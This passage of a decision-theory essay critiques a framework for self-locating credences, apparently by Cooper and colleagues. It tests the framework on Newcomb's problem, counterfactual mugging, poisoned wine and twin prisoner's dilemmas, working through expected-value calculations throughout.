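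In a second version of the twins' story, Theodora's dependence function contains a square root, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it. Dorothea also takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. With the weights Cooper and colleagues choose, Dorothea has credence 5/6 that she is Theodora at one of her awakenings. She therefore expects to gain 5/6 × 3 × 0.2 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6 by cooperating. Always cooperating is also the best plan.

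GGT also leads a causal decision theorist to pay in counterfactual mugging when the predictor runs no simulation. If the prediction has weight 1 and matches the agent's policy, the agent has credence h in being the prediction and 1 − h in being the real agent after Tails. The agent then pays if h > 1/101, the same condition as with a simulation (own calculation).

### Poisoned wine

GGT requires a slope, so it doesn't apply when a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the dependant's behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs can handle all such cases. In their example, a predictor leaves the agent a bottle of wine. If it predicts that the agent will drink with any probability above zero, it poisons the wine. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink.

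Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the prediction, its choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the bottle is poisoned. If it is the real agent, the wine is good, so drinking would gain 1. Drinking therefore looks better if the agent has any credence in being the real agent, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

The proof requires the agent's beliefs to be *faithful* and not *fanciful*. Beliefs are faithful if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and thinks that choosing an act makes that copy more likely to do it. They are fanciful if the agent gives any credence to states that can't occur under its policy. An agent could avoid the wine because it thinks the bottle might be poisoned, but this belief would be fanciful, since its own policy guarantees that there is no poisoned bottle. Both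 requirements seem reasonable, and GGT meets them wherever it applies.

The difficulty arises because the predictor reacts to any chance of drinking, however small. If it instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine only if the simulation drank, the ex ante value of drinking with probability p would be p(1 − p) − 100p² = p − 101p². The best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, which a causal thirder could follow (own calculation).

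Small jumps in the dependant's probabilities can also cause problems. Cooper and colleagues describe games in which a dependant acts twice, each time with the agent's probability rounded down to a multiple of 1/n. For large n, the dependant copies the agent's probability almost exactly. But a theory that makes the best policy ratifiable in all these games must treat the agent's choice as having no effect on the dependant's act. It then makes every randomised policy ratifiable, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

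Dependants must also randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay 1 dollar for one of two boxes, and a predictor has put 3 dollars in whichever box a simulation of the agent didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random. If the agent and the simulation can toss separate coins, choosing a box at random has an expected value of 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars. If their random choices always match, any box the agent buys is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But a causal decision theorist who holds the simulation's act fixed always considers at least one box at least 50 percent likely to contain the money, and so expects to gain by buying it. The policy of taking neither therefore isn't ratifiable.

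### When the predictor runs no simulation

An agent can easily defend some credence that it is being simulated when the predictor runs simulations of it. The agent could not tell whether it was in a simulation, much as Sleeping Beauty cannot tell which awakening she is in. It has less obvious reason to think that it might be a prediction when the predictor has only studied its past behaviour.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. So if the agent believes that a prediction will match its act exactly, perhaps it should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself. They add that an agent can choose badly if it gives credence only to states with the same observation. For example, twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes could each be certain which twin they are, and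 would then both defect.

One objection is that a prediction may not have a point of view, in which case the agent could not be one. Elga's states are centred worlds, each with an individual who is awake at a particular time. A written prediction of "will one-box" sees no boxes, so an agent who sees boxes seems able to rule out being that prediction. A functionalist could reply that anything that predicts the agent well enough must reproduce its reasoning, and that reproducing the reasoning is enough to have its point of view. This is plausible for a predictor that follows each step of the agent's thinking, but someone who knows the agent's habits could be right 75 percent of the time without reproducing its reasoning.

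The functional reason also covers much less than GGT does. It applies only to a dependant that does exactly what the agent does. GGT can also give the agent credence in being a dependant that always does the opposite, with the transformation τ reversing the agent's choice. This dependant doesn't behave like the agent, so shared behaviour can't be the reason for identifying with it.

If any statistical link counts as dependence, GGT even leads to choices that causal decision theorists set out to avoid (own example). Suppose the agent in Lewis's case of the small good and the great evil treats the evil as a dependant with weight 1, and so has credence 1/2 in being whatever determines whether the evil happens. With the earlier numbers, it values taking the good at 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 0.02 × 100 = −0.50. It therefore declines, as an evidential decision theorist would, and Lewis's complaint about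 playing the ostrich also applies to it. To avoid this, a causal decision theorist needs a reason to count predictions, but not medical conditions, as dependants, and GGT doesn't provide one.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the standard they are trying to meet, their ex ante value, is evidential. It treats the dependants' behaviour as changing with the agent's policy, whatever the mechanism. They note that if a predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist planning at any later time would still plan to take both boxes. Someone who thinks this plan is correct has no reason to want credences that make one-boxing look better.

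The credences are also hard to interpret as literal beliefs. The 75 percent predictor can leave the agent with credence 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5 in being the prediction, depending on a weight that nothing in the world determines. If the agent really might be the prediction, we would expect some answers about how likely that is to be better than others. Cooper and colleagues want beliefs that justify good policies, but the weights and transformations come from the slope of the dependence function, which already determines how small changes in policy affect ex ante value. Conitzer's Beauty also did well with reversed credences, but that did not make her beliefs about the coin correct.

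Counterfactual mugging shows how strange this is (own example). Suppose the agent watches a fair coin land Tails and knows that the predictor never simulates anyone. Under GGT with weight 1, it still has credence 1/2 in Heads, so it pays the 100 dollars. But if a bystander offers a bet on Heads, the agent refuses at any odds, because the only bet anyone will settle is the one it makes after Tails. Paying while refusing the bet would make sense if there were a simulation that might be watching a simulated coin. Since there is no simulation here, the only effect of the credence of 1/2 in Heads is to make the agent pay.

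A causal decision theorist who isn't sure how the predictor works has a more ordinary reason to pay. Let s be the agent's credence, before the toss, that the predictor uses simulations that would share its observation. For a thirder or a double halfer, the simulated state now has weight hs, so paying is better if

10,000hs > 100(1 − h).

With a fair coin, this holds if s is above 1 percent. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a thirder one-boxes if s is above 0.1 percent (own calculation). The agent only has to take seriously that it might be in a simulation. It doesn't have to identify with a note or a statistical forecast. If the agent learns that the predictor used only a DNA sample, s falls to 0, so it refuses to pay in the coin case and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
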